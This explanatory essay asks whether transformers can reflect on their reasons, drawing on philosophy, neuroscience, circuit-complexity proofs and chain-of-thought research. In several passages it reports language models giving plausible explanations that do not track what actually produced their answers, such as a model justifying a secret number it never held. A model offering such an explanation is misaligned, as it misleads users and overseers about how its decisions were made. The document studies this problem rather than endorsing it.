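# Measuring reflection in neural networks: single passes, loops and written reasoning

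## What it means to reflect on reasons, and how information moves through a network

Reflection is a mind's capacity to represent and assess its own states and reasons. People assume others have this capacity whenever they ask for a reason and expect a true one. Language models, which are computer systems that produce text one piece at a time, now give reasons for their answers too, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether anything like reflection lies behind those reasons. Part of the disagreement concerns how information moves through the models. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple numerical units arranged in layers, and most language models compute each piece of text in a single pass through a fixed stack of layers. Brains send much of their activity back to earlier stages of processing, and some newer networks do something similar. If reflection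 is a kind of turning back on oneself, researchers might be able to study it by measuring these return paths.

A guessing game shows the difficulty. A user tells a model to secretly choose a number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE", which it does. A few turns later, the user asks which number it chose, and it answers 7. When the user asks why, the model writes that 7 feels more random than the others, which is a reason many people would give too.

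Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses the first part of this game to show that there may have been no secret number at all. Suppose someone plays it many times with the model's randomness setting at zero, so that the model always writes its highest-scoring word, and turns randomness on only for the final reply. Every run is identical up to that reply, including every number inside the network, but some runs then give 7 while others give 3 or 9. Because the runs were identical beforehand, none can have contained its own hidden choice. Even if a model answers 7 every time, it still computes that answer after processing the question. Shkolnikov argues that the answer alone cannot show that a 7 was there earlier, though it might have been, since a model can already lean strongly toward one number. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble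 With Transformers*, report a more obvious failure in which Google's Gemini 3 Fast, playing the same sort of game with numbers up to 100, answered "lower" to a guess of 41 and then "higher" to a guess of 70.

For the model's explanation of the 7 to be reflection, it would at least have to depend on whatever produced the 7. In the randomised runs, a set of scores and a random draw produced it, so an accurate explanation would say that several numbers scored well and chance picked one. "It feels more random" could be a fair description of why 7 scored well, or it could reproduce what people tend to write about the number 7 in training text. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) summarises the problem as "plausibility is not source tracking". The paper acknowledges that readers sometimes rate model-written explanations above those of paid human annotators, but such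 ratings are evidence about the writing and don't show where the decision came from.

### Three grades of reflection

The word "reflection" covers three abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. *Monitoring* means detecting some fact about one's own current internal state, such as uncertainty or an unusual pattern of activity. Giving a *reason report* means correctly stating the considerations that produced one's answer or choice. *Reason evaluation* means judging whether those considerations are good reasons, and changing course if they are not.

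Suppose a language model that screens loan applications rejects one because of the applicant's postcode. It might reliably flag the case as uncertain, because something in the network tracks how close the scores were, but have no access to the postcode's role. That would only be monitoring. If it correctly names the postcode as what tipped the decision, but then rejects the next applicant from the same street for the same reason, it has given a reason report without evaluating the reason. Reason evaluation would begin when the model treated the postcode as a poor ground for refusal and reconsidered the application without it. The model might also write an excellent essay against lending by postcode while postcodes still affected its decisions. This would not count as reason evaluation, because the model would not have identified the reason it was evaluating as its own.

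When philosophers write about reflection, they usually mean evaluating reasons. In her 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard describes a person who feels a powerful impulse, steps back to examine it, and must then ask, "Is this desire really a reason to act?" People can question their perceptions and beliefs in the same way. In Korsgaard's account, animals attend only to the world, while humans can also attend to their own perceptions and desires, and calling something a reason means saying that it has survived this scrutiny. She also holds that knowledge of one's own mental states is no more certain than knowledge of anything else, which is consistent with the fact that people sincerely give reasons that did not move them.

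Her account is hard to measure because it describes what choosing is like for the person who deliberates, whereas every experiment on a network observes it from outside. She more or less concedes this difficulty when she writes that, from outside, it may look as if the strongest desire simply won. She also distinguishes the authority of reflection from its power, since people often fail to do what they have concluded they ought to do and feel guilt or regret afterwards. A single failure to change course therefore does not show that no evaluation took place.

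Korsgaard acknowledges that her view resembles Harry Frankfurt's. His 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" argues that the structure of the will is what distinguishes persons. Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves one to act. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients better, but doesn't want to act on it, so he has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. Frankfurt then compares two addicts. One takes the drug but wishes his craving did not move him to. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, takes it with no preference about which of his desires moves him. Their behavior is the same. The wanton may also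 reason very well about how to get the drug, so skill in pursuing an aim is not evidence that someone has assessed the aim. Korsgaard disagrees with Frankfurt about whether a person can really be a wanton. In her view, someone who acts on every passing desire has already adopted the principle that passing desires are reasons.

Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, brings this tradition closer to something one could look for in a machine by listing six capacities: following the norms of a practice, forming commitments about what is true, keeping them over time, registering conflicts between them or with new evidence, revising the mistaken ones, and accounting for all this to others when asked. He also points out that people usually find out what they believe by considering the world rather than looking inward. Someone who wonders whether she believes that a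 shop is shut will normally check whether it is. Evaluating a reason may therefore depend less on inner observation and more on readiness to be corrected than the word "reflection" suggests.

Any language model will change its output when its input changes, so a changed answer alone doesn't settle Rousse's question of whether a system withdraws a claim because the claim has proved mistaken. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) describes an experiment that roughly fits this question. The researchers showed a model an earlier answer and let it respond again. When they presented the answer as the model's own, it strongly tended to keep it. When they said the answer came from another model of similar size, this bias almost disappeared. Authorship is a poor reason to keep an answer, but it had a considerable effect here. Models have changed a lot since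 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the design is still useful. Researchers can hold the evidence fixed, vary something irrelevant, and see whether the decision changes.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a test that doesn't require looking inside the network. He argues that a system is committed to a goal if it changes its strategy when its own internal limits change, so that it keeps doing as well as those limits allow. The test detects the change of course in reason evaluation better than the judgement, because a system might switch strategies very efficiently and still be unable to name the consideration it had stopped relying on.

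### One token's path through a transformer

Whether a model could report on its reasons depends partly on where information can travel inside it. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In February 2026, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a complete transformer in 200 lines of code. It learns to produce first names, one letter at a time. Each letter is a *token*, the unit a model reads or writes in one step. In large models, a token is a word or a fragment of one. Suppose the model has processed the letters "e", "m" and "m" and must produce what follows.

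The model receives the second "m" as an index number. It looks up a list of 16 numbers for "m" and another list of 16 for the fourth position (a start marker occupies the first), and adds the two. The resulting list is the token's *internal state*, which all the later steps alter.

Next comes *attention*, the only step in which one position takes in information from others. The model multiplies the internal state by three learned grids of numbers and obtains three new lists, the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query encodes what this position needs, the key encodes what it has on offer, and the value is the content it passes on. The model compares the new query with the key of every position so far, the current one included, by multiplying the lists entry by entry and summing. It converts the results into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of the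 values. In Karpathy's illustration, the query at the second "m" might amount to a search for recent vowels. The key of the "e" fits, so the value of the "e" gets a large weight and flows into the internal state of the "m". (The program does this four times in parallel on different slices of the lists.)

A small feedforward network then processes the "m" separately from the other tokens. It expands the 16 numbers to 64, sets the negative ones to zero, shrinks the list back to 16 and adds the result to the original 16. Attention and this feedforward step together make one *layer*. Karpathy's program has one layer, while large models have a hundred or more, each with its own learned numbers. Their internal states are more than 10,000 numbers long. After the last layer, the model converts the internal state into a score for each possible next token, 27 of them here, and turns the scores into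 probabilities. It uses these probabilities to pick a token at random, perhaps "a". The computation from input to scores is called a *forward pass*. The "a" becomes the next input, and another pass begins.

During each pass, the model stores the keys and values it computes at every layer in the *key-value cache*. Each key and each value is the internal state at that layer and position multiplied by a fixed matrix (*InfoFlow KV*, 2026). When a user submits a prompt, the model processes all its tokens in parallel and fills the cache. After that, the model processes only the newest token at each step, adding its key and value to the cache at each layer and comparing its query with all the stored keys (*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, 2026). The stored entries never change. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026)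 includes a formal proposition that later tokens do not change the internal states at earlier positions. The same proposition treats the cache as the state of the whole system, because the cache and the incoming token together determine the next cache.

In the guessing game, the keys and values from the pass that produced the 7 are still in the cache when the user asks "why 7?", and every later position can draw on them. A single-pass model therefore keeps some trace of how it reached its answer, and this information can reach its later explanation. Only experiments can show whether the model uses it.

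At any layer, a token can use only what earlier tokens held on entering that layer. Information moves forward along the text and up through the layers, but never down. Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a story they gave to Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025, in which Fred takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. The model's output included advice on footwear for a river bank, followed by a claim that Fred would very likely find a cash machine there. Tests on a smaller Google model, Gemma 2, suggest how this happens. At the word "bank", the shallow layers held a mixture of both meanings, and only deeper layers resolved it to the river meaning. The shallow layers of later tokens had no access to the resolved meaning, so they started again from the usual associations of "bank". Mozer and colleagues note that newer models make this mistake much less often, though information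 flows in the same direction in all of them.

### Four arrangements that people call loops

A network can feed its results back into its processing in several ways, and writers often call all of them "loops" or "recurrence". Mozer and colleagues sort recurrent transformers by the axis of recurrence, which can be *depth* (up through the layers) or *step* (along the sequence of tokens). They also count how many input tokens the network takes in per turn of the loop. The table applies their two axes to the arrangements that matter for reflection.

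| Arrangement | What returns | Where it enters | How often | Axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, or feedback in the brain | The units' own activity | The same stage or an earlier one | At every time step; in the brain, continuously | Step, or both where later stages feed earlier ones |
| Looped model | The internal states at all positions | The first of the repeated layers | Several times before each token | Depth |
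| Text generation with chain of thought | One chosen token | The bottom of the stack, at the next position | Once per token | Both, but only by way of text |
| Latent thought | A whole internal vector | The bottom of the stack, in place of a token | Several times between input tokens | Both |

A recurrent network's state depends on its previous state and the current input, or sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ). The network overwrites this state at each step, whereas a transformer's cache only grows. Brain feedback is far messier, but Mozer and colleagues think the formula captures the useful part of the comparison with the brain. You can also redraw a recurrent network without loops by copying all its neurons once for each time step and connecting each copy to the next, with the same connection strengths throughout. The loop-free version computes the same thing over those steps, so anyone who bases a theory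 of reflection on loops has to explain what the looped version has that the loop-free one lacks.

Looped models are transformers that apply the same layers several times before writing each token. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write the repeated part as hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ), where h is the internal state, r counts the rounds, and F is a block of layers whose learned weights stay the same in every round. In a model called Huginn, the block has four layers and receives the original input again in each round. Separate input and output layers sit outside the loop. Running a block of L layers R times gives the depth of L × R layers, and none of the intermediate work appears as text.

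In a conventional looped model, each round computes its own keys and values, so the model keeps R separate caches for every layer in the block, as *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026) explains. A new token in its first round can therefore attend only to earlier tokens' first-round keys and values, and it can't use their last-round results until it reaches its own last round. In this respect a looped model works like a deeper stack of layers, so Mozer and colleagues count it as limited by its depth.

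Ordinary text generation contains a loop of another kind, since each token the model writes becomes its next input. *Chain of thought* uses this loop by having the model write out intermediate reasoning and process it before answering. Each written token enters at the bottom of the stack, so a result from the deepest layer can reach the shallowest layer at the next position, which is impossible within a forward pass. Mozer and colleagues still leave the plain transformer out of their classification of recurrent designs, because it handles all positions in parallel during training.

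Each token a model writes can carry only a little of its internal state. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens, a typical vocabulary size according to Karpathy, carries at most about 17 bits, while the internal state behind it may contain more than 10,000 numbers. Writing something down also does not guarantee that it will have any effect. In another of the number games that Mozer and colleagues report, Gemini 3 Thinking wrote in its reasoning that its secret number was 42, but when the player guessed 42, it answered "lower".

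Latent-thought models can carry more information from one step to the next because they don't convert it to text. In COCONUT, the best-known example, the model feeds an internal vector back in as its next input, where a token would normally go, and repeats this several times before it takes in another token. The vector is never reduced to a word, so people can't read it as one. Le and colleagues do not count this as looping, because it adds positions to the sequence instead of repeating layers at the same position.

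We can learn little from a network's wiring about whether it reflects without an account of what reflection requires. A thermostat has feedback, for example, but nobody thinks it weighs reasons. The most demanding of four views holds that reflection needs loops inside the network, so a model that runs through its layers only once for each token cannot reflect, however well it writes about itself. A second view also requires a loop but counts written reasoning as one, because the model takes what it has written back in as input. Functionalists think the wiring does not matter as long as the system does the right things with its own states and reasons. Some sceptics hold that neither behaviour nor self-report can show reflection in a language model, because training on human text could produce both without it.

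## The view that reflection needs loops inside the network

Hardly anyone defends this view as a single thesis. The case for it combines research that ties awareness to feedback between brain areas, Douglas Hofstadter's idea that a self is a kind of loop, and proofs about what a network without loops can't compute. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to stating it. The paper lists feedforward processing, in which information flows one way only, and limited depth among the likely obstacles to "complete introspection", meaning a system's ability to recover an adequate description of its own workings, simulate itself and decide what to modify. People can't simulate their own brains, so a network could fall far short of this standard and still report its reasons as well as a person does.

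### Feedback and awareness in the brain

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme divides the brain's response to an image into two phases. The first is a *feedforward sweep*. In monkeys, activity starts in the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, about 40 milliseconds after the image appears. It passes through areas that respond to shape, motion and faces, and within roughly another 60 milliseconds it reaches even areas that control movement. Meanwhile, higher areas begin sending signals back to lower ones, which starts the second phase, a continuing exchange between them. In Lamme's *recurrent processing theory*, the sweep is unconscious no matter how far it gets, and awareness of the image comes only with the exchange.

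Much of his evidence comes from backward masking, in which an experimenter flashes a target and, less than a tenth of a second later, a second pattern called the mask. People often fail to see a target they would easily have seen without the mask. Lamme, Karl Zipser and Henk Spekreijse tried this on macaques in *Masking Interrupts Figure-Ground Signals in V1* (2002), while recording from neurons in the primary visual cortex. The animals had to detect a figure whose texture differed from its background. Each neuron responds to a tiny patch of the scene, so at first it fires equally for figure and background. Around 100 milliseconds after the image appears, it begins to fire more strongly if its patch belongs to the figure. That difference depends on the wider scene, and there is evidence that higher areas supply it through feedback. When the mask followed quickly enough to make the target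 invisible, the late difference disappeared, but the neurons' first response was intact.

In 2001, Hans Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme found that the late activity was also missing when monkeys overlooked an unmasked figure. Johannes Fahrenfort, Steven Scholte and Lamme repeated the masking experiment with people in 2007, recording electrical activity from the scalp. With the mask, participants did no better than chance at detecting a textured square. Early activity still spread beyond the primary visual cortex, but the later signals that researchers associate with feedback were absent.

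However, a mask might also cut short the target's signal on its way up, and some researchers explain masking without any feedback. Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh (2001) avoided this problem by intervening directly in the brain. A magnetic pulse over a motion-sensitive area made their participants see a moving flash that wasn't there. A second pulse, over the primary visual cortex a few tens of milliseconds later, weakened or eliminated the impression of motion. It had no such effect if it came before the first pulse. To see the motion normally, participants apparently needed the lower area to be working normally when the higher area's signal came back.

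The *global workspace* theory puts the decisive loop later. It holds that the brain consists largely of specialised processes that work unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when a network of long-range neurons makes it available to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the signature of this event, which they call *ignition*. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus, activity jumps to a sustained state that covers the prefrontal cortex and many other regions. The jump amplifies itself and strengthens activity in the circuits that first extracted the information. A stimulus too weak to notice causes only a local wave of activity that soon dies away. When a stimulus is exactly at the threshold, the same image sometimes ignites the network and sometimes doesn't, with few responses in between.

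All this evidence is about whether a subject notices a stimulus. The participants had to say whether a square was there, and nobody asked them what had led them to their answer. The monkeys that found the figure had all the feedback that Lamme's theory requires, yet Korsgaard would not say they were reflecting. Lamme thinks feedback among visual areas is enough for experience even when the subject can't report it. Dehaene and Naccache tie consciousness more closely to report, but they list self-monitoring as a second requirement, separate from the global sharing of information, so a system could have ignition and still be unable to detect its own errors.

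Getting from awareness to reflection requires a further premise, perhaps that nothing can assess a state it isn't aware of. Lucie Charles, Dehaene and colleagues found evidence against this premise in *Distinct Brain Mechanisms for Conscious Versus Subliminal Error Detection* (2013). They showed people a masked digit, asked them to respond to it quickly, and then asked whether they had made a mistake. A brain signal that normally follows errors appeared only when people had seen the digit, but they detected their own errors better than chance even when they hadn't seen it. So at least a weak form of monitoring is possible when a mask prevents awareness. If Lamme is right about what masks do, it is also possible without much of the feedback he considers essential.

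### Hofstadter's loop and what transformers lack

Hofstadter's argument is about selves, so it is closer to what philosophers mean by reflection. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), he describes a brain as a store of *symbols*, patterns of activity that stand for things like dogs, hunger or a particular friend. A creature with enough symbols eventually forms one for itself. This self-symbol influences what the creature does, and the creature then perceives what it has done and how others react, which changes the symbol. After many years, the self-symbol is so stable and so useful for explaining the creature's behaviour that the creature takes it to be what controls that behaviour. Hofstadter calls this a *strange loop*, and he thinks an "I" consists of nothing more.

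Hofstadter compares the self to a video camera pointed at its own screen, which shows screens within screens without end. But he doesn't think the camera has even a small self, because it recognises nothing in the picture. The loop he cares about runs between a system and its model of itself, and he leaves open what wiring could support it. In a 2023 interview about language models, he said it made no sense to him that deep thinking could come out of a network that fires in only one direction, and added that this just showed he was naive. By 2026, in an essay that Dehaene and Naccache quote, he was writing that when words behave like the things they refer to, there is thinking behind them, and with it a genuine "I". A network without loops might meet that standard, because it depends on what a system does with words.

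Dehaene and Naccache point more specifically to the lack of autonomous recurrent activity. They were commenting on work at the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers had found a small set of concepts in the middle layers of the language model Claude that the model is ready to report. The two neuroscientists see many parallels with the human workspace, but they call this lack a key difference. Loops within the cortex, and between the cortex and the thalamus, keep the brain's workspace active even without outside stimulation, while a transformer computes only in response to input. They write that, at first sight, a transformer has no strange loop with which to model its own processes and gradually develop a self. It also can't reproduce the spontaneous activity of a resting brain, which sleep and anaesthesia disrupt.

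They also mention two facts that may reduce the difference. Successive layers carry out successive steps, so depth in the network could play the part that time plays in the brain. And a model that keeps writing does have a loop, because its output becomes part of its input.

Researchers can test the first of these points by looking for ignition. Dehaene and Naccache proposed showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast, to see whether a reportable concept switches on suddenly while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. Anthropic's researchers later ran a related analysis with ambiguous inputs. Early layers represented the ambiguity, and later layers quickly settled on one reading in an all-or-none way. The model has no feedback within a pass, so this sudden commitment doesn't require loops. Each layer can move the representation a little further in the direction the previous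 one took, but the layers can't sustain the result by their own activity.

They also suggest presenting a stimulus exactly at threshold many times and looking for two separate groups of responses. This would be harder to do with a model because, as in the secret-number game, identical inputs would produce identical internal states. The model would respond to the same image in the same way every time unless the experimenters added noise. They don't need to add noise to a brain, because its ongoing activity differs from one trial to the next.

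The philosopher David Chalmers writes about consciousness rather than reflection, but he raises a similar objection. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) ranks the lack of recurrent processing, or loops, among the strongest reasons to doubt that the language models of the time were conscious. He thinks it reasonable to give at least a one-in-three chance that consciousness requires such processing, and he cites a survey in which just under half of consciousness researchers accepted Lamme's kind of theory or found it promising. He expects the objection to be temporary, since engineers can build recurrent language models. Until a few years before he wrote, most language models were already recurrent. They were *long short-term memory* networks, which feed their own activity back at every step. If loops of this general kind were enough for reflection, those older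 and weaker models would have been better candidates for it than the transformers that replaced them.

### A state that climbs the stack

The computational argument for loops doesn't depend on any theory of awareness. Weighing reasons often means keeping a running judgement and updating it. A loan officer reads that an applicant has missed two payments, then that she was in hospital at the time, then that the hospital bill is still unpaid. Each fact changes the officer's assessment, which in turn affects how the officer interprets the next fact. Mozer and colleagues call this *state tracking*.

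Suppose a transformer with 80 layers computes its first assessment at layer 5. Combining that assessment with the next fact takes at least one more layer, so the second assessment can't appear before layer 6, or the third before layer 7. After at most 75 updates, no layers are left to compute another. A recurrent network doesn't have this limit because it puts each new state back where the old one was.

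The story about Fred and the river bank shows an early stage of this climb. In Mozer and colleagues' diagram of it, the river meaning emerges only at the sixth block of layers, so the first five blocks can't use it later. The diagram draws on work by Michael Lepori, Mozer and Asma Ghandeharioun, who found that errors occur when the model forms its answer before the settled meaning can influence it. Mozer and colleagues also point out that the model switched meanings without saying anything like "oh wait". A person who noticed the switch would probably have said something.

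Even so, later tokens can read the river meaning from the seventh block on. With this architecture, the mistake is easy to make but avoidable, which fits with newer models making it less often.

The guessing game is even weaker evidence. As Mozer and colleagues explain, a model can play this game without having a number in mind, as long as it keeps track of the range its answers allow. Gemini contradicted itself after only three guesses, which won't exhaust the layers of a modern model, and it could reread all its earlier answers in the conversation. In the other version of the game, the secret number 42 was written out in the model's reasoning, where even the first layer could read it. So a shortage of layers can't explain either failure.

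### What a fixed number of layers can't do

Proofs give firmer support. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal gave the central proof in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), which compares transformers with circuits made of simple gates. A *threshold gate* takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if enough of them are 1. The class *TC0* contains the problems that such gates can solve in a fixed number of levels, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow with the input, but no faster than some fixed power of its length. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) explains that a simple procedure must also exist for constructing the circuit for each input length.

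Merrill and Sabharwal proved that every transformer with a fixed number of layers falls within TC0, provided that the precision of its internal numbers grows only logarithmically with input length. For a million tokens, that means a small multiple of 20 bits. If a problem lies outside TC0, training cannot make a single pass solve it for inputs of every length.

A shell game is probably such a problem. A ball is hidden under one of five cups in a row. Someone rearranges the cups 1,024 times, and you have to say where the ball is. The obvious method is to follow the ball, which takes 1,024 steps in sequence.

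Many helpers working at once can find the result faster, because any two successive rearrangements are equivalent to a single one. For example, swapping the cups in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, moves the cup that started in place 1 to place 3, the one in place 2 to place 1, and the one in place 3 to place 2. With 1,024 moves, 512 helpers can each combine two neighbouring moves at the same time, leaving 512 moves. Then 256 helpers reduce those to 256, and so on. After 10 rounds, a single rearrangement remains, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The helpers still do 1,023 combinations in total, but the whole process takes only as long as ten combinations done one after another.

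A transformer can work like this too, because it processes all the positions in a prompt in parallel. But ten levels are enough for only 1,024 moves, twice as many moves need 11, and a million need 20. The depth has to grow as log n, where n is the number of moves, while the depth of a given transformer is fixed. With two cups the problem is easy, because you only need to know whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and threshold gates can determine that in a fixed number of levels. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that with five cups the problem is as hard as any in *NC1*, the class of problems that circuits of ordinary two-input gates can solve in a number of levels proportional to log n. If NC1 is larger than TC0, then no transformer with a fixed number of layers can play the five-cup game at every length.

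How much this matters in practice depends on the model's depth and the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can recognise any *regular language*, a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check by reading one symbol at a time. The shell game is one example. Such transformers can also determine whether two points in a network of links are connected, which resembles following a long chain of inferences. Their construction uses several layers for each level of combining, partly because the model must compute which positions to combine. With 32 layers, it handles sequences of up to 107 symbols and networks of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the limits are about 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. Under this construction, our 1,024 moves would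 therefore exceed the smaller model's limit but fall well within the larger one's.

Merrill and Sabharwal also found that making a network wider is a poor substitute for making it deeper, because the width would have to grow faster than any power of the input length n. Written reasoning can also overcome the limit, but the number of written steps has to grow faster than log n. Mozer and colleagues caution that a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. In Merrill and Sabharwal's own training experiments on regular languages, however, the depth that models needed closely matched the theory.

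The impossibility half of the argument assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ, which nobody had proved as of August 2026, according to *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems. Complexity theorists generally expect them to differ, but the lower bounds they can prove are tiny. One of the best, from 1997, concerns parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A threshold circuit with d levels needs at least about n^(1 + 2.41^(−d)) wires to compute the parity of a string of length n. At five levels, the exponent is roughly 1.012, so the bound is barely more than one wire per input symbol. Yet a similar bound would be enough to separate the two classes if someone proved, for every constant c above 1, that a hardest problem in NC1 needs at least about n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires.

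AI systems have recently settled several old problems in this field, so the question of whether TC0 and NC1 are equal could be settled too. In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, because circuits that only add and multiply could be much weaker than ordinary ones. TC0 and NC1 are traditional classes. If they turned out to be equal, the five-cup game would no longer show that a single pass has this limit.

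### How many steps reflection takes

The limits apply to long chains of dependent steps, such as following a ball through a thousand moves, and it is far from obvious that reflection always involves such a chain. To detect its own uncertainty, a model may only need to detect that two possible answers have similar scores, which could take a few layers.

Reporting a reason could be harder, depending on the layer at which the reason took effect. Suppose an 80-layer model rejects a loan application, and the postcode becomes decisive at layer 60. When the user asks why, only the last 20 layers can read this result from the cache. They would have to identify the postcode as the reason and begin putting it into words. Nobody knows how many layers this takes in general. Twenty may well be enough, but a reason that took effect at layer 78 would leave only two.

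The missing loop matters most when the model evaluates its reason. Suppose the last 20 layers also conclude that a postcode is a bad reason to refuse someone. Reconsidering the application without it would mean rerunning the earlier layers that interpreted the applicant's income and payment history, this time leaving the postcode out. Within a single pass, a conclusion from layer 70 can't reach those layers. The model could still reconsider if its upper layers had learned to repeat the assessment, or if it had weighed the application with and without the postcode in parallel from the start. Otherwise it has to write something down and read it back in.

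Combining steps in pairs may not help much here either. The combined effect of any two moves in the shell game fits in a list of five entries. But if a judgement consists of the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and each new fact can change any answer depending on all the others, a full table of the combined effect of two facts would need an entry for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. Real deliberation is usually simpler. If considerations merely count for or against a loan, a network can add them up without any chain of steps. Mozer and colleagues also note that a model can store parts of a state separately and update each one independently. The loop view is most convincing for reasons that change one another's significance, like the hospital stay that excuses the missed payments.

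Even where reflection needs a loop, looped models may have the wrong kind. Mozer and colleagues argue that repeating layers in depth does not allow a network to track a state indefinitely. Each arbitrary update to the state must appear in a higher layer or a later round than the current state, so the model eventually runs out of rounds. This is compatible with what Merrill and Sabharwal proved, because in their construction the number of rounds grows with the input and the updates can be combined in pairs. Extra rounds could still help with reports that need only a bit more depth, and experiments on looped models can test this.

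Counting the loops in a network is a poor way to measure what it can keep track of, let alone whether it can reflect. *State-space models* pass a state from each token to the next, so they nominally have the loop that transformers lack. But Mozer and colleagues report from earlier work that these models are no more expressive than an ordinary transformer when their updates are linear. Some versions with other update rules can do more.

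The designs that satisfy the argument send results from deep layers back to shallow ones as each new token comes in. In one version, the internal states at all earlier positions keep changing until they settle. This is much closer to the brain, where returning signals alter the activity that produced them, whereas a transformer's stored entries stay the same. These networks train slowly because they have to go through a text in order, while a conventional transformer can learn from every position at once. Merrill and Sabharwal had already suggested that any architecture parallel enough to train at massive scale would probably have limits similar to the transformer's. As a compromise, Mozer and colleagues propose training an ordinary transformer first and adding the feedback connections later.

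## The view that written reasoning supplies the missing loop

People who hold the second view count a model's written reasoning as a real loop. They grant that the network alone runs in one direction, but they treat the network and its growing text as a single system that takes in its own results at every step. On this view, a model may be able to reflect when it has room to write and unable to when it has to answer at once.

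### From state to text and back

Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) make the argument most explicitly, in *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought ≃ Recurrent*. At each step t, a network produces a hidden state hₜ, the vector that holds its working so far, and an output oₜ, the single token it derives from that vector. They call a process *recurrent* if it computes each state from earlier states, hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, …, hₜ₋ₖ). An *autoregressive* process computes each state only from earlier outputs, hₜ = g(oₜ₋₁, …, oₜ₋ₖ).

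Their example is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Remembering the last two numbers is enough to continue the sequence forever. But someone who has recorded only whether each number was above 1,000 has to start again from the beginning to work out the next one, even though every record is correct.

A model that plays chess by writing only its moves is in a similar situation. A move doesn't describe the board, so Zhang and her co-authors argue that the model must work out the position again from the whole list of moves each turn. If it first writes a description of the board, it can continue from that description. They write this as hₙ → o₁…oₖ → hₙ₊ₖ, meaning that the model turns its state into k tokens and then recovers the state by reading them. The conversion loses some information, so they claim only an approximate equivalence. Still, the number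 of dependent steps the system can take grows with the number of conversions.

When GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to say immediately whether a list contained an odd or even number of some item, it was right 48% of the time, about what guessing would give. With written reasoning, it was right 92% of the time. On multiplication, written reasoning raised its accuracy from 0% to only 56%, so having the loop did not guarantee that the model used it well.

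The argument holds only if the tokens can express the network's state. A chess network whose only tokens are moves can't describe a board, and a protein model whose vocabulary is 20 amino acids can describe very little. Zhang and colleagues would not count such a network as recurrent, even if it had the same layers as a language model and read its own outputs. This matters for reflection because, by the same logic, a language model can put a reason through the loop only if it has words for it. It has a word for a postcode, but many of the patterns that influence a network's decisions may have no name.

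### How much computing power written steps buy

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate any circuit of T gates by writing about T tokens. Each token is the output of one gate, which the model computes by looking up and combining the two earlier values that the gate needs. Each written result is fed back in at the first layer, so the number of layers doesn't limit how deep the circuit can be. They use this to explain an early experiment in which a model that wrote a row of dots before answering did no better than one that answered immediately. The dots gave the model more passes but recorded no intermediate results.

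Merrill and Sabharwal proved something similar for Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a long tape, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). With t written tokens, a transformer can imitate t steps of such a machine. The model can't erase anything it has written, so it keeps a log of changes instead of a tape. To find the current symbol, it adds up the recorded movements to get the machine's position on the tape, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what was written then.

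*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results as of August 2026. The table gives the main ones for an input of n tokens. Some assume a simplified kind of attention that spreads its weight equally over the best-matching positions.

| Written steps | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| About log n | Nothing outside TC0, the same limit as for a single pass |
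| About n | Every regular language, including the five-cup shell game, but nothing that takes a Turing machine more than about n² steps |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of n |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

As the first row shows, a few written steps add little to what a single pass can compute. Suppose a model writes ten yes-or-no tokens before answering a question about 1,024 symbols. It could write only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different strings. A wide circuit can examine all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written after the previous ones. This takes more gates but hardly any more levels. With 1,024 written tokens, there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ strings, too many for any circuit of feasible size to examine.

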